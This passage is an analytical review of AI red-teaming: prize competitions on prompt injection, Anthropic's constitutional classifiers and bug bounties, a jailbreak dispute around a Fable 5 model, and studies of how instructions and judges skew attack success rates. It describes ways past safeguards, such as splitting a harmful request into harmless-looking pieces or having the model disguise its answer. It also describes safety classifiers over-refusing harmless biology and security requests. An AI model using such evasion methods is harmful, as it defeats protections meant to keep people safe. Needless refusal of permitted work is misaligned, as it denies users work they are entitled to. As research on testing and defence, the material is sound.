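The experts cost about 11 times as much per success as the prompt injection contest, but this comparison favors the contest because hired experts are paid for every hour, while competitors who win nothing work for free. If all 464 competitors had shared the $40,000 equally, each would have received $86 for up to three weeks of attempts. The two groups also faced different models and tasks, and many of the contest's successes were close copies.

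The average also combines models with very different costs per success. The prize money comes to about 15 cents per chat if divided evenly over all chats. At that rate, a success against Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.70 and one against Claude Opus 4.5 cost $29. As models improve, organizers will have to pay more for each success or accept fewer successes.

### Who receives the attacks

Dziemian and colleagues divide the data among three groups.

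| Recipient | Data |
|---|---|
| Participating AI companies | Complete attack data on their own models and on open models |
| UK AI Security Institute and US CAISI | All data from the competition |
| Everyone | The test software and 95 attacks on Qwen, an open model, that did not work on any closed model |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes plans to use the data to improve CAISI's own security tests and to advise on the design of later contests. CAISI does not train commercial models, so giving it all the data does not by itself make those models safer.

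Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had originally succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen worked against Opus 4.5. Attacks that succeed against the strongest models are therefore the most useful to everyone else. The companies' share of the data is less useful because the sharing rules don't give Anthropic's competitors the attacks that succeeded against Opus.

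Anthropic, by contrast, has few successful attacks to learn from. About 12,000 chats with Opus 4.5 produced only around 60, a success rate of 0.5%, and the company would probably learn little from attacks on weaker open models. "Complete" data presumably also includes failed attempts, which may be worth keeping because including them usually improved the training data in Kaushik and colleagues' study.

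### The missing evidence on training

Gray Swan's two papers and Anthropic's account of external red-teaming for Claude Opus 5 show companies using competition attacks mainly for testing. None of the three documents reports an experiment in which a company trained a model on the attacks and then measured whether later attacks succeeded less often.

Anthropic replaced ART with a newer benchmark from a later round of the prompt injection competition, containing 1,130 attacks in 28 new scenarios. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against its successor, Opus 5. Anthropic does not credit this improvement to competition data. The company evidently has other sources of training material. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* describes professional red-teamers attacking Opus 4.8 in 129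 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of training.

Results from other companies are also a reason not to assume that sharing attacks leads to safer models. OpenAI collaborated on the competitions, and Willison (2026) notes that the system card for GPT-5.6 has a short section on training against prompt injection. Yet on the newer benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts beat the strongest version of GPT-5.6 20.0% of the time, barely less than the 20.8% for GPT-5.5. Dziemian and colleagues do not name Google among the companies that helped design the scenarios, but its models improved considerably. The rerun attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Part of that difference arose because competitors had attacked the older model directly but not the newer one.

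Competition attacks can also reach developers indirectly. Gray Swan sells an automated attacker called Shade, and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Shade's training includes attack techniques from the Arena. Reflection AI, which develops open models, used Shade to attack its model Beam during development. Individual attempts seldom worked, but with up to 200 attempts per scenario, Shade succeeded in most of the prompt injection scenarios. Against one fixed attack in Reflection's own tests, Beam had failed only 3.1% to 3.6% of the time. Shade thus revealed weaknesses that the fixed test had largely missed. These results can guide further training, but they do not show that the training worked.

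Shade also has limits as a measure of progress. Its success rate in Anthropic's coding tests fell from 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8 to 0.56% against Opus 5, with extended reasoning on for both. Gray Swan had optimized Shade against earlier models, so some of the drop may be due only to outdated attack methods.

More attacks do not guarantee better training data. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers in Canada, China and Sweden with two automated attackers. One collected 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282. The most effective of three new attacks succeeded against a small model in 19 of 40 difficult tasks after training on the larger set, compared with 11 of 40 after training on the smaller set. The larger set also gave worse results in three of the four versions of the experiment. The researchers attribute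 this at least partly to repetition of the same few tricks. The test was small and involved no human attackers, but the near-identical successful attacks from Gray Swan's competitions could cause the same problem.

A developer could fairly easily test whether training on competition data helps a model resist new attacks. According to Reflection AI, Gray Swan ran the prompt injection competition in late 2025 and had repeated it five times by August 2026. The developer could train one copy of a model on attacks from one round, leave another copy unchanged, enter both under aliases in the next round, and compare how well they resist live competitors in new scenarios.

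### The October 2026 relaunch

On October 20, 2026, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with its largest competition yet, again on indirect prompt injection. Kahn reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes, more than seven times the earlier contest's fund, and that new scenarios would appear each week until November 2. No results appear to be public as of early December.

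This time competitors attacked models with their safeguards switched on, running in the same kind of software companies use in their products. The success rates should therefore be closer to what real attackers would achieve, but they won't be directly comparable with the earlier range of 0.5% to 8.5%. Gray Swan tests some models without safeguards in private arenas, where it vets participants and has them sign confidentiality agreements.

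Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work. In 2024, a clever competitor could usually jailbreak even the most robust chatbots within about a day. Attacking an agent requires more technical skill, because the attacker has to set up a realistic environment and find a way to get text or images to the agent. The Arena's online community has stayed at about 15,000 people, but Fredrikson said it would be shrinking if the company had not worked to keep members engaged. The new site offers beginners' challenges and training certificates, and Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could still become "pretty competent" without years of experience.

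Reflection AI, one of the sponsors, also arranged 1,500 hours of red-teaming of Beam through two other companies, Handshake and Mercor. This work covered subjects that a public contest on prompt injection would not, such as biological weapons, self-harm and child safety.

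## Anthropic's bug bounties and the Fable 5 classifier, 2025 and 2026

Gray Swan's competitions pay for any attack that the judge accepts. Anthropic's own bounties have mostly offered money for rarer universal jailbreaks, single methods that each unblock a whole class of harmful requests. Making a chemical or biological weapon takes many steps, and a novice cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so a method that worked on one question in five would be of little use. The safety classifiers in these bounties learned mostly from text that language models had written, and human attackers mainly checked whether the training had worked.

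### Training data from a list of rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started from a constitution, a written list of allowed and forbidden subjects. Explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, for example, while helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is not. They turned the list into training data as follows:

1. A language model with no training in refusal wrote requests covering every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
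2. Programs translated and paraphrased these examples or recast them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A model wrote further attacks, some of them several messages long, from descriptions of known techniques.
4. The researchers added ordinary harmless requests and answers to limit over-refusal.
5. They fine-tuned one classifier to check users' messages and another to check the chatbot's answers.

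After each word or word fragment in an answer, the answer classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If p_t is the estimate at position t, training mainly reduces the sum of −log p_t over all positions for a harmful answer, and the sum of −log(1 − p_t) for a harmless one. The classifier therefore learns to recognize harmful answers early, and the system can stop them partway through.

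When a new danger appears, the developer can add a rule and generate new examples without recruiting anyone. Classifiers trained on more of this generated data caught more unfamiliar jailbreaks at the same rate of false alarms.

### A bounty of up to $15,000

Anthropic tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 of them were active, meaning they sent at least 15 messages and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Over two months, participants tried to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on this (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417).

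A language model compared each answer with what an unprotected model would have written, and an answer counted as a success if it contained at least half as much of the relevant detail. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, but nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required about as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no participant succeeded on more than six across all their reports combined.

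Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 per hour of work and $840 per report. Gray Swan's prompt injection contest paid about $4.60 per success, but Anthropic's participants spent an average of about 42 hours on attempts for every report submitted.

Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that the bounty's goal was a single universal jailbreak, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. He is right for training purposes, since a partial jailbreak shows where the classifier fails just as well as a complete one. The bounty did collect partial jailbreaks, and payouts rose with the number of questions answered. More than 30 reports got an answer to the easiest question, and only four got an answer to the hardest.

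The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, which made it too strict for any real product. A filter that blocks that much will also stop many attacks. But the scoring probably made the system look weaker than it was. Many of the best reports earned points with harmless-looking rewordings or very long answers, which Sharma and colleagues thought would help a real attacker much less than their scores implied.

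One report that at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak had instead exposed a programming error, which let up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) reach the user after the classifier had flagged an answer. The error was serious, but training data could not have fixed it. The same was true of the outdated component that Microsoft's red team found in a video product.

### Five days without a winner

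Sharma and colleagues then built a less strict version that used less compute. They described many more allowed subjects in the constitution, adjusted the thresholds and used smaller models as classifiers. In an automated test with jailbreaks about chemical weapons, attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate in 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, which could be chance, and increased compute use by 23.7%.

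In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected by classifiers, to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the accompanying paper, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Four entrants got through all eight questions, all in the last two days. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

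If the hours were spread evenly over the week, a 1,000-hour test would have ended on the second day, and Anthropic would have reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Failing to find one in 1,000 hours is therefore only modest evidence that none exists. Cash prizes may also have mattered, since Anthropic did not announce them until the third day.

The participants had two advantages over real attackers. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in a real product it could have responded to suspicious activity.

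### Redesigning the classifier after the attacks

Anthropic promised to use the demonstration's findings in later versions. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that, in further testing, some attacks broke a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces and others had the model disguise its answer. Both kinds worked because one classifier saw only the user's message and the other saw only the answer.

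The remedy was a classifier that reads the two together, which cut successful attacks by more than half in tests with human attackers. Dinan and colleagues had found a similar problem in 2019, when their classifier missed insults that depended on the previous message. In both cases, the attacks showed that the classifier needed more of the conversation as input, and that more examples alone would not have fixed the problem.

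Reading both sides of a conversation increased computation by 50%, so Anthropic added a small program called a probe to screen every conversation first. The probe reads the model's internal activity and passes suspicious conversations to the larger classifier. This reduced the extra computation to about 1%. During a month of real use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests.

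Attackers made 198,000 attempts on the new system over 1,700 hours and found one high-risk weakness but no universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) credits HackerOne, the British and American government institutes and the nonprofit FAR.AI with red-teaming it. Anthropic thus used outsiders' attacks to improve a defence, but it did not measure how much of the improvement came from the outsiders' findings rather than its own researchers' ideas.

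### The bounty before Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. It also gave a small group of security partners the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic considered the model's hacking and biology skills too dangerous for general use, so when Fable 5's classifiers detected a request for them, the older, less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead.

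To train the hacking classifiers, Anthropic gathered examples of harmful conversations and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it was most worried about, according to its system card (Anthropic, 2026). It then repeatedly added attacks by its internal automated red-teamers, a source OpenAI also relied on for GPT-6 Astra. Outside attackers again served mainly as testers.

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that an external bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. According to the system card, most of this effort went into a public competition on Gray Swan's Arena, where people attacked Opus 4.8, protected by very similar safeguards, rather than Fable 5 itself. By June 5 they had made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on a single, relatively simple task. A smaller, private competition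 targeted Fable 5, and none of its 2,000 submissions succeeded.

| Test | System under attack | Effort | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private bounty | Prototype classifiers | about 4,700 hours | 0 |
| Public demonstration, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers | about 3,700 hours | 1 |
| Tests of the redesigned system | Two-stage classifiers | over 1,700 hours | 0 |
| Public bounty, 2026 | Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's | about 1,000 hours | 0 |
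| Private bounty, 2026 | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | 0 |

All 2,000 private submissions failed. If they had been independent, this would imply with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.15% of such attempts succeed, since 0.9985^2,000 is about 5%. But people reuse ideas, so the evidence is weaker than that. Anthropic also acknowledged that participants could not automate attacks through direct access to the model or rewind a conversation after being blocked.

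Specialists got further in less time. In a few hours, the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about hacking. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, though not a complete long task. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, found a way to make the protected Opus 4.8 exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser and spent five days adapting the method to the launch version of the safeguards. Another company, 10a Labs, tried for 20 hours to obtain ransomware and failed.

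These results favour invited experts over a crowd, but the two groups worked under different rules. The bounty rewarded only completed hacking tasks, while the institute counted an answer to one question as progress. Anthropic's automated attacker, which was allowed to rewind, completed 5% of a set of short tasks against Fable 5, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 73% against Opus 4.7.

### A claim on X and a report from Amazon

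Soon after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a company spokesperson replied that the hacker had only gotten past the model's own refusals and had not defeated the separate classifiers. Anthropic also said that Fable 5 had not written some of the answers and that the others contained only general, publicly available information.

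Researchers at Amazon reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of the report, and on June 12, three days after the launch, it applied export controls that barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model. According to a source familiar with Anthropic cited by Fortune (2026), the company had 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

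Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how much the bypass had unlocked. According to a later article in Fortune (2026), officials held that it gave access to dangerous hacking capabilities, and Anthropic's argument that other models could do the same did not persuade them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that all eight other models the company tested, including the small, older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

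Anthropic's explanation depends on what it calls a safety margin. To avoid missing dangerous requests, it sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak unblocks requests within the margin but not the harmful behaviour the classifiers are meant to prevent. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unblocks a whole class. Anthropic considered the Amazon bypass minor.

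Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, largely agreed. Anthropic had shown her the Amazon report, and she told Axios that the government seemed to have reacted far more strongly than the researchers' findings justified (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Kahn (2026) reports that she found the bypass easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it.

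Anthropic's own comparison with other models is the best public evidence in the dispute. It supports the company but covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Ruling out the officials' concern would require testing the same bypass on flaws that only a model as strong as Fable 5 can find. Anthropic states that the bypass did not expose an ability to find such flaws, but it gives no separate results on harder flaws.

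### Over 99% blocked

Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in the report, in consultation with the government. Few outside findings have led so quickly and visibly to a retrained safeguard. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic said the remaining answers were not detailed enough to help an attacker. The government lifted the export controls on June 30, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

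The new classifier also increased over-refusal, flagging harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish the size of the increase. Users had already complained about the original safeguards. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* gave "What is protein?" as an example of a question that tested how strict they were. In SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, an IBM researcher complained that Fable 5 rejected even harmless tasks, such as reading a blog post, if they had any connection to security.

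The 99% figure measures robustness to one known attack. Anthropic had trained the classifier to block that attack, so a high score was to be expected. In the WildJailbreak experiments, too, the model that best resisted the dataset's own jailbreaks did much worse on older ones. A classifier can also block a technique without learning to recognize it, simply by flagging more ordinary code. The increase in false alarms suggests that this happened to some extent.

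Even against the known technique, an attacker could keep trying until one attempt got through, although repeated blocks might draw Anthropic's attention.

The US government's CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". An outside test is more relevant to new attacks than the 99% figure, but without CAISI's methods or success rates, it is hard to tell how much the retraining improved the safeguards.

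Further tests followed with Claude Fable 5.1, released in September. Anthropic's system card describes 74 hours of attacks by Trajectory Labs, which sent over 6,500 requests. The testers found no universal jailbreak and never obtained a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, they obtained one by combining its answers to innocent-looking requests with work by a weaker model. This will be hard to stop with a classifier that evaluates one conversation at a time, because each request may be acceptable by itself.

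### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners are drafting a common standard so that companies and governments can agree on how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic published an early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, after Fable 5 returned. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes an attacker further beyond existing tools, including other AI models |
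| Breadth | The same technique works on more targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into a real attack takes less effort and less skill with language models |
| Discoverability | Attackers can obtain the technique more easily |

The four scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the result, for example if no quick fix exists, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy to find it is.

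Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw that month, when by assumption no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak serious. A jailbreak that gets the same output from a model today scores CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

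The Amazon bypass would score at or near zero on capability gain if Anthropic's account of it is correct. Officials evidently thought the gain was larger, so the two sides could have used the same scale and still assigned the bypass different levels, but they would at least have seen what they disagreed about. The scale is harder to apply when the comparison models have their own safeguards, because reviewers must then decide whether a capability counts as widely available if people can reach it only by jailbreaking another model.

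A severity level is also a poor guide to a finding's value as training data. It helps a company decide how fast to respond, but a CJS-0 jailbreak may reveal a gap that would later let through something worse. Training on every minor bypass, however, can fill the data with borderline requests labelled as harmful, which causes more false alarms for the model's users.

### Correcting for too much caution

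Anthropic changed the biology classifier because of false alarms rather than a jailbreak. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked so that people could use the model for other work while the company refined the safeguard. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) describes how Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to set out harmless uses in detail, with advice from internal and external experts. The company then generated new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier.

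In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. People could now ask Fable 5 to interpret a lab result or explain a symptom, but requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. It did not report how many such requests the old and new classifiers missed, so it is unknown whether the change reduced safety, or by how much.

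Anthropic also relaxed its hacking safeguards. Fable 5.1 blocked much less defensive coding work than Fable 5, and Anthropic allowed it to look for vulnerabilities in source code, a task that appears to include much of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. An example labelled "block" in June could therefore need the opposite label in September. A company that keeps old attacks as training data has to recheck their labels whenever its policy changes, or it will keep training the classifier on rules it has abandoned.

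### Where outsiders can report a flaw

*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for possible hacking jailbreaks when Fable 5 returned. The September system card states that Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5, but it does not give the number of submissions, accepted reports or payments from the programme. Anthropic has also not shown that any submission has entered its training data.

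A bug bounty covers only the kinds of flaws the company chooses to include. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarize a 2025 proposal by 34 experts in fields such as machine learning, security and law. They point out that most AI bug bounties accept only security flaws, and want developers to reward reports of other safety problems too. They also call for a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules, because a company's terms of service may forbid the testing that finds flaws.

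Under the proposal, researchers would fill in a standard form giving the system and version, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it breaks. If the flaw is a bad answer, they would also report how often it appears, which would help a training team distinguish a reliable weakness from a lucky attempt. A Disclosure Coordination Center would then pass the report to every company affected. The Amazon case suggests this could be useful, because Anthropic found that models from OpenAI and the maker of Kimi could produce the same exploit code, yet the export controls and retraining that followed concerned only Anthropic's models.

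## How instructions and scoring rules change the findings

The bounty hunters and invited experts who attacked Anthropic's safeguards in 2026 worked under different instructions and scoring rules, which may explain some of the gap between their results. Two studies from November 2026 measured how large such effects can be, one by varying the instructions and the other by varying the judge.

### Thirteen ways that instructions differ

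Michael Feffer, who led the 2024 review of six red-teaming exercises, also led *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. His team reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated, and found that their instructions differ in 13 ways, including length, required expertise, time allowed, incentives, and whether they give examples or define harm. Time limits ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks.

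Organizers often give human red-teamers limits, such as a ban on deleting data, but tell attacking models to ignore ethical rules.

### 22,500 simulated attacks

The team then tested whether such differences matter, starting from five real sets of instructions. Four came from Anthropic's 2022 crowdworker project, Xu and colleagues' attacks on chatbots, the Korean study of *jibangdae* stereotypes and the 2025 agent competition. The fifth was written for cybersecurity professionals.

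1. A language model rewrote each text for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. For physical harm, the levels were "physical harm", "loss of life", and loss of life with a request for instructions to make a named poison.
2. The same model read each version, wrote 100 attacks and refined them with PAIR.
3. Five open models faced the attacks. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results.
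4. Another model scored each answer from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

| Feature of the instructions | Success rates |
|---|---|
| Detail about the risk: low, medium, high | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Length: short, medium, long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| Examples: given, not given | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm: given, not given | 15.1%, 18.7% |

Attacks succeeded more often with the most general and the most specific descriptions of the risk than with the middle level. The rise from the middle level to the most specific came entirely from psychological harm, where the success rates were 20.7%, 16.0% and 22.7%, from general to specific. For the other two kinds of harm, extra detail only lowered the success rate. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, attacks for physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time with the general description and 5.3% with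 the most specific one, probably because naming a poison triggers refusals. An organizer therefore can't assume that either vague or precise instructions will lead to more successful attacks.

Switching to a different kind of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for switching to a different target model. Those factors would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. So a crowd looking for psychological harm and an internal team looking for physical harm could report different rates for the same chatbot even if they were equally skilled. But all the variables in the analysis together explained only about 10% of the variation in results.

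The findings on examples and definitions are weaker than those on the level of detail because the team did not add or remove examples or definitions. It compared the two original texts that had examples with the three that did not, and did the same for definitions, so any other difference between those texts could explain the differences in results. When a stronger model wrote the attacks, the effect of examples was not statistically significant on one of two tests (p = 0.083).

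No people took part in these simulations, so applying the results to human testers is an inference. Models readily imitate examples and may refuse when given a formal definition of serious harm, whereas a crowdworker might skim both. The researchers present the simulations as a reason to run human studies. If the pattern held for people, it would have favoured Anthropic's 2022 crowdworkers, who received suggested topics and no definition of harm, over Meta's Llama 2 testers, who received definitions and only a few examples.

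### How instructions steer people

There is some direct evidence that human testers test what their instructions tell them to. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind had 225 people attack a chatbot by following computer-generated instructions. Each set of instructions named a rule to break, a level of aggression and a kind of use, such as searching for information. For hate speech and stereotypes, it also named a group to target. Testers chose the exact topic themselves. The company paid them by the hour so that they had no reason to rush.

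The researchers sorted samples of conversations from DeepMind, Anthropic's crowdworkers and the 2023 DEF CON event by subject. Sexism, racism and hatred of particular groups accounted for 51% of the DeepMind sample, 15% of Anthropic's and 7% of DEF CON's. DEF CON's participants, whose tasks involved hidden card numbers and incorrect sums, talked far more about passwords, personal data and mathematics.

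The three projects also used different testers and chatbots, so instructions may not explain the whole difference. The comparison covers only what people attacked, not how often they succeeded. A developer who trained on the DEF CON conversations alone would still have few examples of prejudice, but that would not show that volunteers are bad at finding it.

### Eight judges, one set of answers

Scoring rules can change the results even after the attacks are over. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the rest borrowed a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the model they used as a judge.

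The team then ran eight judges from those papers on the same 1,040 answers from two older models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Each model had received 520 harmful requests with an automated attack attached. Wan read every answer and counted 48 successful attacks. In the table, "phrase matching" counts every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success.

| Judge | Success rate, Llama 2 | Success rate, Llama 3 | Real successes missed (of 48) | False successes |
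|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan's own labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | | |
| Phrase matching | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
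| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

Llama 2 and Llama 3 were about equally vulnerable according to Wan's labels. With the HarmBench classifier, Llama 2 appeared more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 3, though this difference could be due to chance. With OpenAI's moderation tool, Llama 3 appeared more vulnerable, and that difference was statistically significant.

The two judges made errors for different reasons. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 real successes against Llama 3, and 14 of those involved misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI's tool receives only the answer, not the request, and seems to flag answers that contain dangerous words. Of the 34 Llama 3 answers it wrongly flagged, 32 contained a stock refusal phrase, mostly in reply to requests about bombs or other weapons.

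Some disagreements were about what counts as harm. In response to one request for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Llama Guard and OpenAI's tool flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier treated it as parody. Wan counted any attempt to help with weapons or hacking as a success, even if the steps would not work, but counted fake news only if it was plausible enough to do harm. Someone using a different rule would have counted differently, so the 48 successes are only a reference point.

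The score required to count as a success also changes the success rate. When GPT-4o rated answers from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted and 1.3% if only a 5 counted.

Wan and colleagues also tried a much stronger attack, and all eight judges ranked it far above the first. The choice of judge is therefore most likely to mislead when results are close, as they may well be when comparing a good crowd with a good internal team.

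### What judging errors do to training data

A lenient judge, one that too readily counts attacks as successful, adds false failures to the training data, which are acceptable answers that the developer then tries to correct. In a check of 500 answers from models that process speech, *SARSteer* (2025) found that its judge had marked 43 safe answers as unsafe and missed only three unsafe ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal and then added something harmless, such as an explanation of the danger or a legitimate alternative. Bai and colleagues had wanted chatbots to respond in much this way. A developer who replaced these answers with bare refusals would teach the model to over-refuse.

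Refusals wrongly scored as failures can also train a model to refuse less. For example, OpenAI's moderation tool might flag a refusal because it mentions a bomb, and the developer might then enter that refusal as the worse answer in a ranked pair.

A strict judge discards real failures. Training data chosen by the HarmBench classifier would have contained few of Llama 3's fake news stories, and retesting with the same classifier would not have revealed the gap. Judges may also mainly miss subtle harms. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), the judge cleared 26 of 270 answers that human experts considered harmful, all 26 of them subtle cases, and wrongly flagged only ten.

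None of these studies trained a model on the faulty labels, so the size of the effect on a finished chatbot is unknown.

The problem of false failures grows as models become safer. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the success rate that a judge will report on average:

reported rate = t × s + f × (1 − s)

In Wan's test, phrase matching accepted about 85% of successful attacks and wrongly accepted about 2.7% of failed ones. The true success rate was 4.6%, but phrase matching gave a rate of 6.5%, and 60% of the attacks it accepted were real successes. If the true rate fell to 0.5% and the error rates stayed the same, the measured rate would be 3.1%, and only about 14% of the accepted attacks would be real successes. A ninefold drop in the true rate would therefore look like a roughly twofold drop, and most of the accepted attacks would be unfit for training.

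Repeated attempts also raise the chance of a false success. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful, then 1,000 harmless answers will produce at least one false success about 63% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, some of them from a method that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. People considered only 1,437 of them, or 22%, harmful. (The paper prints 78% beside that number, evidently by mistake.) On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did only slightly better on average than a coin flip. That sample left out the many plain refusals that any judge would get right, so the result understates the judges' overall accuracy.

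Prize competitors can make thousands of attempts, and they earn money whenever the judge wrongly counts one as a success. Salaried employees have less reason to exploit a judge's mistakes. Unless people check the results, a weak judge may therefore inflate a crowd's success rate more than an internal team's. Gray Swan partly guarded against this in 2025 by using a stricter judge to choose attacks for its benchmark.

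### How practitioners check their data

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* reports interviews with 22 people who work with red-teaming datasets. Twelve had created their own and ten had reused existing ones. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry, so the interviews are weak evidence about what companies do.

Practitioners who reused data usually inherited its definition of harm. One used OpenAI's moderation tool to find adversarial prompts, then kept only those whose answers Llama Guard classified as unsafe. OpenAI's tool missed 35 of the 48 successes in Wan's test. Another practitioner questioned the labels and removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because they did not match his understanding of the law. A third, working abroad, struggled to decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful because the law there differed from the law at home.

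Most checking is automated because there is so much to check. One interviewee had helped run a competition with more than two million chats. Eight of the 22 interviewees used people for at least some of the checking, but most of the 22 had no particular criteria for choosing annotators. One pointed out that only professionals could assess instructions for making poison gas, but none had worked with experts from outside computer science on red-teaming.

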